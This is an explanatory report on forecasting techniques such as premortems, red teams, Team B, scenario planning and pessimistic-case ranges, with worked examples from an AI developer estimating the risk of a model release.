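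White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, dispute that the special instructions work better than simply asking for a second guess. Students who merely guessed again often repeated their first answer, and the original measure was the median improvement across questions. Anyone who repeats more than half of their answers has a median improvement of zero, however much their other answers improve. The difference between the two groups disappeared when White and Antonakis used measures that repeated answers did not affect. In a reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) maintained that people can gain accuracy by averaging several of their own estimates, a broader claim that doesn't depend on the special instructions.

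Those instructions also differ from a pessimist's. Forecasters following them consider whether their first estimate was too high or too low, whereas someone assigned to expect trouble will nearly always say that it was too low. If a developer can get an independent estimate from a second analyst, the 7.1% figure suggests doing so before asking the first analyst to argue against her own.

Another person may also take a pessimistic scenario more seriously than the person whose work it describes. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, had students describe how they would complete an assignment if everything went badly. These students predicted roughly the same completion time as students who had imagined everything going well, and they were no more accurate. They considered their own worst cases implausible, but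 people predicting someone else's completion time did take pessimistic scenarios into account. Similarly, the engineers who built a model may write an alarming account of its failure and leave their risk estimate unchanged, while a colleague from another department changes hers after reading it.

### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for project teams whose members were reluctant to voice their doubts. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the exercise. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes separately writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards,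 the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The exercise gives everyone the pessimist's role, which avoids some of the problems with devil's advocates. Nobody stands out as disloyal, and people can voice doubts they really have. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had said nothing in a long planning meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

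Klein bases the premortem on a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people in that study who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Collins adds that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the study did not measure accuracy or confidence. On this account, Klein overstates the result when he writes that imagining an event as having already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

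Longer lists of reasons for failure might mislead a forecaster. In a premortem, a group assumes that a release has failed and explains why. If a developer runs one for each of ten releases, the staff will find plausible reasons for ten failures, even if seven of the releases would have gone well. To improve the forecast, someone has to estimate how likely each reason is to apply to the model being released.

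Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested whether premortems reduce confidence. As Collins reports, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu, using one of five methods. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Confidence rose after the students thought of solutions, most of all in the premortem group. The experiment had no outcome to show how confident the students should have been. If the plan was sound, the premortem moved them further from the truth than the other methods did. The later rise in confidence is just as hard to judge, because it was justified only if the solutions would have worked.

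A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff comes closer to measuring accuracy. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to review a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Senior faculty members rated the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and they were more likely to identify the rare, severe problems that the original project had missed.

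This is good evidence that premortems help experienced people find hazards, and it is much more relevant to a developer than a study of students. But the experiment covered only one project, which was known to have gone badly, so a team that always predicts disaster would also have done well. The teams gave no probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether premortem teams would have raised false alarms about projects that succeeded.

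Premortems may also skew the reasons people give for failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, on basketball and American football predictions, health goals and word puzzles. Imagining failure lowered participants' confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led them to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and those who imagined failure did no more than the others to improve their results. In a developer's premortem, staff might write "a customer misused the model" more readily than "we tested the filter only in English". The researchers could have scored the basketball and football predictions against the actual outcomes, but they reported confidence, not accuracy.

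Sniezek gave groups of five students 14 months of sales figures from a campus shop and asked them to predict the next month's sales. Collins reproduces the results in *Improving deliberation*. Some groups had to think of every reason why sales might be higher or lower than the average of their members' estimates. This reduced the error by 1.3% compared with that average. Free discussion reduced it by 0.8%, and the Delphi method, in which members give anonymous estimates over several rounds, reduced it by 2.3%. The experiment had too few groups for these differences to mean much. But a review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi beat a simple average of individual estimates in 12 of 14 comparisons.

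Miller and Rosenblum (2017), drawing on experience with national security strategy, warn that news of a premortem in government can leak and undermine support for a policy, and that some participants may use the exercise to water down a plan or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They have therefore held premortems quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. This probably encourages candour, but it means nobody can later check which warnings came true.

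### Attacking a judgment or playing an adversary

"Red team" can refer to two jobs. A red team may attack a judgment, for example by looking for errors in the analyst's reasons for a 10% forecast. Or it may play an adversary, such as a criminal who wants the model's help with fraud, and try to predict what that adversary would do. A 2009 CIA handbook of analytic techniques separates the two. It groups devil's advocacy with other "contrarian" techniques, and uses "red team analysis" for an attempt to think as a foreign leader or group would.

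The two jobs supply different parts of a risk estimate. Suppose testers playing the criminal get past the developer's filter in six attempts out of ten. That suggests an attacker of similar skill would have roughly a 60% chance of success, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to try. If the chance of such an attempt in the first year is 5%, this route adds about 3 percentage points to the risk of an incident, and if it is 50%, about 30. A team attacking the judgment could ask where the 5% came from, since the testers' results don't explain it.

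Collins finds some evidence that red teams are useful in mock trials and war games, but little general evidence that they improve group decisions. Playing the adversary has stronger experimental support, mainly from the work of the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong.

In 2002 Green published a test based on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and artists' occupation of a museum. Role-players read a description of a conflict, took the parts of the people involved, and negotiated. Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. Other participants read the same description and used unaided judgment to pick the decision they thought most likely. The role-players' forecasts were correct 64% of the time, compared with 28% for unaided judgment and 37% for experts in game theory.

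Acting out the conflict appears to be essential. Green and Armstrong reported in 2011 that when people only thought carefully about each party's position in nine conflicts, students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, little better than the 28% expected from guessing. An analyst who sits at her desk and tries to "think like an attacker" is using this method. Groups that played the roles and interacted were right 60% of the time.

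There are three reasons to be careful with the large gap between 64% and 28%. The 2002 figure for role-playing comes from 158 forecasts of only six conflicts, so the method may have looked good because it suited those six. Each role-play forecast also took about six people, and each unaided forecast fewer than two, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of acting from the effect of using more people. Finally, participants named one outcome, without a probability. If a developer ran 100 role-plays and 20 ended in an incident, it could call the risk 20%, but the experiments don't show whether such figures are calibrated.

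The conflicts also had a few known parties who had to reach a decision, which is more like negotiating with a large customer than releasing a model to millions of strangers. Role-playing might help the developer predict how a particular fraud ring would respond to a new filter. It is less suited to accidents, in which nobody is trying to cause harm.

### Team B

The best-known red team in the history of intelligence challenged the CIA's yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. In the mid-1970s, members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the estimate was too complacent. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outsiders examine the same intelligence and write competing reports. One group studied missile accuracy, another studied air defence, and a third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what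 the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. "Team B" usually refers to this third group.

The organisers deliberately picked members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did, as the team's own report acknowledged. The members were authentic dissenters, so the usual complaint about devil's advocates did not apply. But everyone knew in advance that the team would find the CIA too optimistic, so only its specific arguments could count as evidence, as with an assigned advocate. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the exercise for drawing on only one segment of expert opinion.

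Some of the team's claims could be checked. It thought that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. There was no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines without using sound, but the team suggested that one might already be in service. Almost no evidence can refute an argument of that kind, because finding nothing counts as a sign of successful concealment.

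The CIA's own forecasts were also too high. An internal review in 1989 found that every major estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. On that question, Team B was pushing the agency to raise forecasts that were already too high.

Yet the pessimists' suspicion had some basis in the record. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. An agency that corrected for those errors would have raised its later forecasts, as the pessimists wanted, and made them less accurate. Correcting for past errors is a useful alternative to assigning a pessimist only while the errors keep going in the same direction. If an AI developer's early models caused more trouble than it expected, correcting for that might lead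 it to overestimate the risks of later models after its safeguards have improved.

Pipes continued to defend the exercise. He was mainly concerned with Soviet leaders' intentions, above all whether they accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war or were preparing to fight and win one. Counting bombers does not settle that question. But claims about intentions are much harder to score than claims about bomber numbers, so a red team that wants others to be able to check its work should attach numbers and dates to as many of its claims as it can.

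### Red teams in intelligence work

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, American intelligence agencies made more use of devil's advocates, red teams and similar exercises, which they call structured analytic techniques. In 2016, RAND Corporation researchers reported that the agencies had no systematic way of evaluating these techniques. In a small sample of intelligence publications the researchers reviewed, those that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes. As in the torpedo experiment, the techniques broadened what analysts looked at, but nobody had scored the resulting forecasts.

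Two years later Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues raised a more basic objection, arguing that the techniques treat each bias as if it ran in only one direction. An exercise meant to reduce overconfidence can leave analysts underconfident, and an agency that doesn't measure both errors won't notice. Their criticism also applies to most of the experiments on premortems, in which researchers treated a fall in confidence as a success without knowing how much confidence was justified.

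## How imagining scenarios changes probability judgments

Premortems and red teams focus on what could go wrong. In scenario planning, a group describes several possible futures, good and bad, and considers how its plans would work in each. People who use scenario planning mostly want to prepare for the future and don't claim to predict it. But an analyst who spends a day imagining how a release could end in disaster may then estimate the risk differently.

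### How scenario planning works

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces scenario planning to American and French government agencies, which began using it in the 1950s for policies whose effects would last for decades. The oil company Shell took it up in the late 1960s, and other companies became interested when Shell responded well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it.

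*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular version of scenario planning called Intuitive Logics, which has eight stages. A group first chooses an issue, such as harm from the developer's new model in its first year. It then lists the driving forces that could affect the issue, such as falling prices, new regulations and the skill of criminals. Next it draws diagrams that link related forces by cause and effect, with each diagram leading to one outcome. For example, lower prices and easier connections to other software might affect how much customers let the model do unsupervised. For each diagram, the group names the two most extreme forms of the outcome that it considers plausible.

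In the fifth stage, the group picks the two diagrams whose outcomes are the most uncertain and have the most effect on the issue. The developer might choose how much customers let the model do unsupervised and how well its safety filter stops criminals. Each has two extreme outcomes, so there are four combinations, from a closely supervised model with a strong filter to an unsupervised one with a weak filter. In the last stages, the group adds details to each combination and writes a story of how it came about.

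None of these stages requires a probability. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of scenario techniques, describes their purpose as preparing for several plausible futures, not just the expected one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) likewise recommends using scenarios to test how robust a strategy is. The developer might find that the ability to withdraw the model within an hour would help in all four futures, while a second filter would help in only two. It could act on this without deciding which future is most likely.

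It is hard to tell whether scenario planning improves a company's performance. Phadnis and colleagues mention a field study that linked it to faster growth and higher profits, but point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it. Researchers have therefore mostly studied how it affects people's judgments.

### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Suppose the developer's analyst writes a story with five steps. A customer connects the model to its email system, a criminal discovers the connection, he finds a request that gets past the filter, the model sends fraudulent emails, and nobody notices until people have lost money. If each step has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A sixth step with the same chance would lower it to 26%. Adding a detail cannot make a story more probable, because the new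 detail must also turn out to be true.

Added detail can make a story seem more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In an experiment they described in 1983, some professional forecasters at a conference estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The typical estimate for both events was about three times as high as for the break alone, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

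The analyst could make the same mistake by giving "a serious incident" a 10% chance and then giving her email story 15%, although the story is only one kind of serious incident. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, but she can't tell which by logic alone. She may have forgotten about email fraud when she said 10%, or imagining the story may have made it seem more likely than it is.

Derbyshire and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's observation that people treat the plausibility of the scenarios they think of, or the difficulty of producing them, as a clue to how likely an event is. Consistent with this, students who had to list many ways of doing badly in an exam became less worried than those who listed three. A colleague who writes well may therefore raise everyone's forecasts more than one who knows more about the model.

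### Splitting a risk into causes

Splitting a general event into specific causes can also raise its judged probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with "support theory". They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which they called its support. A description's judged probability is its support divided by the total support for it and its alternative.

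Suppose an analyst gives "a serious incident" a support of 1 and "no serious incident" a support of 9, so she estimates a 10% chance of an incident. A colleague then asks her about "a serious incident caused by fraud, an accident, or anything else". The longer description may remind her of evidence she hadn't thought of. If it doubles the support for an incident to 2, her estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%.

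The same can happen if she judges the three causes separately. She might give a 7% chance that the year's first serious incident will be a fraud, 6% that it will be an accident, and 5% that it will be something else, which again adds up to 18%. These causes don't overlap because only one incident can be first. If she instead judged the chance of each kind of incident happening at any time in the year, the three figures could correctly add up to more than the chance of at least one incident, because a year could have both a fraud and an accident.

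The increase makes the estimate more accurate if the true chance is above 14%, halfway between the two estimates, and less accurate if it is below. Tversky and Koehler found an example of each when they asked students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole put them at 58% of deaths, while the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The true figure was over 90%, so splitting the category made the answer more accurate. For unnatural causes, splitting raised the total from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure, which was below 10%.

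If splitting adds about 8 points to the forecast for every release, the shift is uniform. Splitting could produce a differential shift if the list includes causes that apply only to some releases, such as email fraud for models that can send email. The developer should also ask the same questions each time. If it asked about incidents in general last year and about three separate causes this year, an increase from 10% to 18% may reflect the new questions rather than a more dangerous model.

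Support theory also suggests a reason to prefer contrasting scenarios to a pessimist, who describes only the ways a release could go wrong. If the staff also describe how the year could pass safely, the support for "no serious incident" might double from 9 to 18. The analyst's estimate would then return to 10%, or 2/(2 + 18). Real judgments won't balance this neatly, but describing both sides at least avoids pushing the estimate in only one direction.

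Leaving a cause off the list can be just as misleading. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some participants saw a full diagram, and others saw one without several important branches. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have assigned nearly half of all failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only about 14%. Professional mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. If the developer's list contains only fraud and accidents, adding a line for "anything else" probably won't make up for the missing causes.

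### Multiplying many steps

Estimating the probability of each step in a story and multiplying can make a forecast too low, because small underestimates compound. Suppose each of the five steps in the email story has a 63% chance given the earlier ones, so the whole story has about a 10% chance. If the analyst estimates 50% for each step, she gets about 3%. Each estimate is only 13 points too low, but her final figure is less than a third of the true one.

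Her errors are likely to be in the same direction if she forgets that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose the developer has two filters, and each misses 10 out of 100 dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates suggests that one request in 100 will get past both. But if both filters miss the same 10 requests because those are in Portuguese, all 10 will get through, since the second filter is certain to miss any request the first has missed.

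The product of the steps' probabilities also covers only one route to an incident, so the analyst still has to add the chances of the others. Someone who wants a particular result can lower the estimate by dividing a story into more steps, since ten steps at 80% each give 11%, or raise it by adding more causes. The analyst can guard against this by estimating the risk both as a whole and in parts, and explaining any large difference between the results.

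### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts, asking them to imagine a range of futures for Canada, including ways the country might break up, and for the Japanese economy. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and the economist Bryan Caplan summarises them in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the alternatives added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of them will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

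Tetlock thought this happened because the experts moved from a vague possibility to increasingly specific ones. They might imagine Quebec leaving Canada, then the eastern provinces staying close to Ontario while Alberta considered joining the United States. Each story was vivid and plausible, and it became hard to keep the other possibilities in mind. Support theory explains the totals in a similar way. Describing one future in detail increases its support without reducing support for the others by the same amount.

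Some experts were much more susceptible than others. According to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, the effect was greater for specialists than for well-informed people from other fields, and greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. It also grew as the scenarios became more detailed.

The effect of scenarios also depended on how people thought. Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". In his main study, Collins reports, foxes had better calibration and discrimination. But scenarios distorted foxes' forecasts more, especially when they specialised in the topic. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss strange futures, which usually made their forecasts worse but protected them from this distortion. A developer would probably pick knowledgeable, open-minded staff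 for a scenario exercise, and Tetlock's results suggest that their probabilities would need the most checking.

Probabilities that add up to more than 100% are difficult to correct. Suppose a developer's analyst estimates the probabilities of four outcomes, writes a detailed scenario for each kind of incident, and then estimates the probabilities again, this time with a total of 158%.

| Outcome of the first year | Before | After writing scenarios | After dividing by 1.58 | After subtracting 14.5 points |
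|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | 90% | 80% | 51% | 65.5% |
| First incident is a fraud | 4% | 30% | 19% | 15.5% |
| First incident is an accident | 3% | 24% | 15% | 9.5% |
| First incident is a data leak | 3% | 24% | 15% | 9.5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **158%** | **100%** | **100%** |
| Chance of any serious incident | 10% | 78% | 49% | 34.5% |

LeCompte reports that when experts learned their probabilities did not add up to 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities from the scenario exercise. In the table, returning to the original forecast gives a 10% risk, and keeping the new proportions gives 49%.

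Subtracting the same amount from each of the four probabilities gives 34.5%. This correction improves her Brier score whichever outcome happens, by 0.08 if the score adds up the squared gaps for every outcome. The total of 158% was therefore an error she could have reduced without knowing anything about the model. But this doesn't show that 34.5% is a better estimate than the original 10%.

If the developer asked only for the chance of a serious incident, it might never notice such an error, because there would be no total to check. It should also ask for the chance of no incident and require the answers to add up to 100%. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament gave a similar warning when they taught participants to write scenarios.

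The evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they made forecasts inconsistent. Caplan says the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte calls the evidence for lower accuracy limited, which seems right, since the exercises covered only two countries and one of them, Canada, came close to a very different result. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6% to 49.4%. If a few more had voted for it, raising the probability of a break-up might have looked wise, although a total of 158% would still have been wrong.

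Imagining other outcomes may be more useful for reviewing past forecasts. After a release has gone well, staff may believe they were always confident that it would, which makes it harder to learn from their forecasts. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock recommends imagining how the past could have gone differently, because this reminds people how uncertain they once were. LeCompte reports that some such exercises partly corrected experts' memories of their forecasts. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%. A written record of the original forecasts is more reliable and doesn't have this side effect.

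### Effects on confidence

People who promote scenario planning often claim that it reduces overconfidence. Schoemaker tested this in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) by asking business students to forecast quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's profit margin or market share. The students gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

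Schoemaker knew that stories could distort probabilities, and suggested that scenario planning works by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. As with premortems, lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with. Wider ranges alone don't show an improvement, which depends on how often the true values fell inside them. The study also had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because someone asked them again.

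Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They had psychology students forecast things like the world's population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Students who had read at least one scenario were more confident than a control group that had read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, or because the business students knew more about the topics they were forecasting. Nobody can check the 50-year forecasts until the 2040s.

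Phadnis and colleagues then studied experts judging real plans. They held three workshops at American transport agencies, which were deciding how to invest in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. In the first two, participants said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. They answered before the exercise, after studying one scenario in depth, and again after hearing how the investments fared in all the scenarios.

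The full exercise barely changed participants' average confidence. In the first workshop, they were highly certain of 158 of the 343 judgments beforehand and 157 afterwards. In the second, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. But 55% of the individual judgments in the first workshop and 69% in the second changed, with increases and decreases cancelling out.

The average can therefore stay the same even if judgments of good and bad investments changed differently. The workshops can't show whether this happened, because nobody will know for decades which investments were good. They also had no control group, so some of the changes may have occurred only because people often answer the same question differently the second time.

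When participants changed their judgment of an investment after a single scenario, the change usually matched how useful they considered the investment in that scenario. In the second workshop, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable when participants considered the investment useful, and 69% became less favourable when they considered it wasteful. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so a participant's opinion of a port could depend partly on which scenario she received. A developer that gives its staff only a pessimistic scenario should expect it to influence their view of a release in the same way.

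Participants who were already certain changed their judgments less often. About 36% of the judgments held with the highest confidence changed after a single scenario, compared with almost 70% of the others in the first workshop. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone at the highest level of confidence can't become more confident. Still, a short scenario may have little effect on engineers who are sure that their filter works.

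### Effects on choices

Scenarios may also change what people choose to do. In the third workshop, at a federal agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts to choose among investment strategies that ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The least flexible strategy received 65% of the recommendations before the scenario exercise and 50% afterwards.

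In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts more directly. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a way of managing a fishery whose future was very uncertain. Some saw the uncertainty presented as scenarios and others saw it as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that worked well across the full range of possible futures, which seems largely due to their paying more attention to the worst cases.

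Whether such a choice is better depends on the probabilities. Suppose a developer gains 10 units from a full release if all goes well and loses 40 if there is a serious incident. With a release to a few customers, it gains 5 or loses 10. If the risk of an incident is the same for both, the full release is better on average when that risk is below about 14%, and the limited release is better when it is above. An analyst who believes the risk is 10% but keeps thinking about the worst case may still choose the limited release. Her choice gives up 1.5 units on average if her estimate is right, but protects the developer if it is much too low. Some developers would reasonably accept that loss, particularly if their past forecasts have been unreliable.

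### Asking for surprises

Scenario planners often avoid probabilities because they think asking what is "plausible" leads people to consider more extreme futures. Derbyshire and colleagues doubt this, since people judge plausibility by comparing a story with what they already know. They also argue that a low probability can mislead when it is based on little knowledge. For example, a 10% risk based on ten similar releases looks the same as a 10% risk based on a guess, but the guess leaves more room for surprises.

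To test the effect of wording, researchers recruited 264 people online who had a degree or equivalent qualification but were not experts on the subjects. After a short training exercise, participants studied diagrams of the forces affecting Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. They saw the latest figures, then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked some for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "probable" ones.

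Asking for surprising values widened the ranges for both house prices and deaths. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low surprising values was £174,000 to £213,000, depending on how complex the diagram was, compared with £83,000 to £100,000 for plausible values and £66,000 to £85,000 for probable ones. The difference between plausible and probable values was small for house prices and not statistically significant for deaths.

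The result for deaths is less convincing. Among people who saw the simpler diagram, the surprising ranges averaged about 40,000 deaths, but answers varied so much that a few very large ones probably account for much of that average. Among people who saw the more complex diagram, the surprising ranges averaged about 10,100 deaths, slightly less than the 10,700 for the plausible ranges.

The experiment measured how extreme the values were but did not compare them with what later happened. It suggests that a developer who asks an analyst for a "plausible worst case" may get only a bad but fairly ordinary year. If the analyst says that a plausible fraud would have 50 victims and a surprising one 5,000, the developer can check whether its emergency plan would cope with 5,000. To include that case in a risk estimate, the developer would also need to know how likely the analyst thinks it is.

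## Base, optimistic and pessimistic cases as ranges

Many organisations ask for three numbers instead of one. Before the release, the developer might ask its analyst how many users the new model will seriously harm in its first year. She might answer 5 in the optimistic case, 40 in the base case and 120 in the pessimistic case.

She could mean several things by 120. She may mean that there is a one-in-ten chance of a worse outcome. Statisticians would call that the 90th percentile here, because high numbers are bad, but the 10th percentile for something like investment returns, where low numbers are bad. She may instead mean the worst outcome she finds plausible, which could leave a 1% or a 20% chance of something worse. Or she may mean the worst possible outcome, although for a popular model that would be far more than 120.

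A pessimistic case can be scored only if it is a percentile. If the model harms 150 users, an analyst who meant "plausible" can reply that unlikely things happen, and there is no stated frequency to check that against. A worst possible case is wrong if any outcome exceeds it, but an analyst can avoid that by naming an enormous number. People often mix up these meanings. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010) used "worst case scenario" for a value that forecasters expected the outcome to fall below one time in ten.

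### Counting the misses

If the pessimistic case is a true one-in-ten value, about one outcome in ten should be worse. Suppose the developer has records for twenty earlier releases, and in seven of them, rather than the expected two, the model harmed more users than the pessimistic case allowed. The analyst's pessimistic cases were too mild, because if each release had an independent 10% chance of exceeding its pessimistic case, seven or more of the twenty would do so only about once in 400 such records.

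Twenty forecasts are too few to reveal smaller errors. Even with perfect pessimistic cases, four or more misses would occur about 13% of the time, and no misses about 12% of the time. The seven misses suggest a true miss rate of 35%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 59%. If all seven releases shared one faulty filter, the record is even weaker evidence, because the developer has seen only one independent failure.

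The test matters for the release decision because a pessimistic case implies a probability. If the developer defines a serious incident as harm to more than 120 users, the analyst's pessimistic case amounts to a 10% forecast of an incident. Her record suggests the figure should be nearer 35%. Under the 20% limit from the earlier example, the developer would release the model at 10% but block it at 35%.

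Forecasters can use the same record to test the whole range. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall between the optimistic and pessimistic cases, should be 80%. If one of the twenty outcomes was better than the optimistic case and seven were worse than the pessimistic case, coverage was 12 out of 20, or 60%. Counting the two kinds of miss separately is useful because they call for different corrections.

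An analyst could also pass the test without knowing anything. If she wrote a pessimistic case of a million harmed users for eighteen releases and zero for the other two, she could easily get exactly two misses. A scoring rule can prevent this by giving her nine penalty points for every user by which the outcome exceeds her pessimistic case, and one for every user by which it falls short. If her case is 120 users, she gets 270 points when the model harms 150 and 80 when it harms 40. If her case is a million, she gets nearly a million points either way. Raising the case by one user removes nine points if the outcome is worse than the case and adds one if it isn't, so her expected penalty is lowest when she sets the case where the chance of a worse outcome is 10%.

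### Finance executives

The largest record of this kind comes from Duke University's quarterly survey of American finance executives. The executives gave their expected return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year, a low value with a "1-in-10 chance" of a worse return, and a high value with the same chance of a better one. In the version of their paper published in 2013, Ben-David and colleagues analysed 13,346 of these forecasts from 40 surveys between June 2001 and March 2011.

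| Period | Worse than the low value (should be 10%) | Inside the range (should be 80%) | Better than the high value (should be 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm market, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters when investors expected large price swings | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The executives' average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. From 1950 to 2011, the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points.

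A pessimist would not have fixed this, because lowering all three numbers would have reduced the misses at the bottom but added to those at the top, which were just as common. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the same survey, found that the executives' expected returns were about right on average. According to Benefits Canada, a trade publication that covered the study, both the average forecast and the average return were about 5%. The executives needed wider ranges around the same base case. They widened their ranges after a miss, but not nearly enough.

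In the calm years between 2003 and 2006, only about 5% of returns were worse than the executives' low value, so their pessimistic cases looked too cautious. A developer with a short record of several releases without trouble could draw the same conclusion about its own pessimistic cases just before a bad year.

The sample is smaller than it looks, because thousands of executives were forecasting the same few outcomes. There were only 40 quarterly surveys, and their one-year forecast periods overlapped. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for this, and the gap between actual coverage and 80% was still more than five standard errors. Only 5% to 8% of the people they contacted replied to a typical survey, though they found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply.

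Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. An analyst may therefore give too narrow a range for her own product, even if she knows it well and it is easier to predict than stock prices. Expertise doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence either. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in a paper on overconfidence in interval estimates, asked information technology professionals and students for 90% ranges on questions about the industry and about the students' university. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

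### Stock analysts

Some investment banks have their analysts publish a "bull" (optimistic), "base" and "bear" (pessimistic) value for each company's shares. Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016), in *Can Analysts Assess Fundamental Risk and Valuation Uncertainty*, found that the gap between the bull and bear values reflects risk, since wider gaps predicted larger errors in the analysts' long-run valuations, in either direction. When the range was lopsided around the base value, the errors tended to be lopsided too. They also found that analysts became better at judging risk after the financial crisis, which may have made them more aware of it.

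This result resembles good discrimination, but it isn't evidence about coverage. Suppose an analyst gives one company a range of $90 to $110 and another a range of $50 to $150. If the second valuation usually misses by more, she can tell which company is harder to value, even if both ranges are much too narrow. Doubling the width of every range would leave that ranking unchanged, so the result doesn't show whether a bear value is a one-in-ten or a one-in-three outcome.

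The analysts' base cases may need checking too. In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, Piotroski and Joos compared each analyst's published price target with her own bull and bear values. The target's position between them partly reflected the company's risk and partly behavioural factors, and it helped to predict how wrong the target would be. A developer could check its own files in the same way, and question its base cases if they are always just above the optimistic ones.

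### Energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook* contains a main projection, called the reference case, and several alternative scenarios. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) compared the scenarios with ranges built from the agency's past errors. They built the ranges from projections and outcomes up to 2002, then tested them on the outlooks published from 2003 to 2014 (except 2009). The test covered 18 quantities, including the price of natural gas and total electricity sales.

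They used the continuous ranked probability score, which is better when a forecast places more probability close to the actual value. A range therefore scores worse if it misses or is needlessly wide. For a forecast of a single number, the score equals the size of the error. A bell-shaped distribution based on past errors beat the scenarios for all 18 quantities. For gas prices and electricity sales, adding the scenarios barely improved on the reference case alone.

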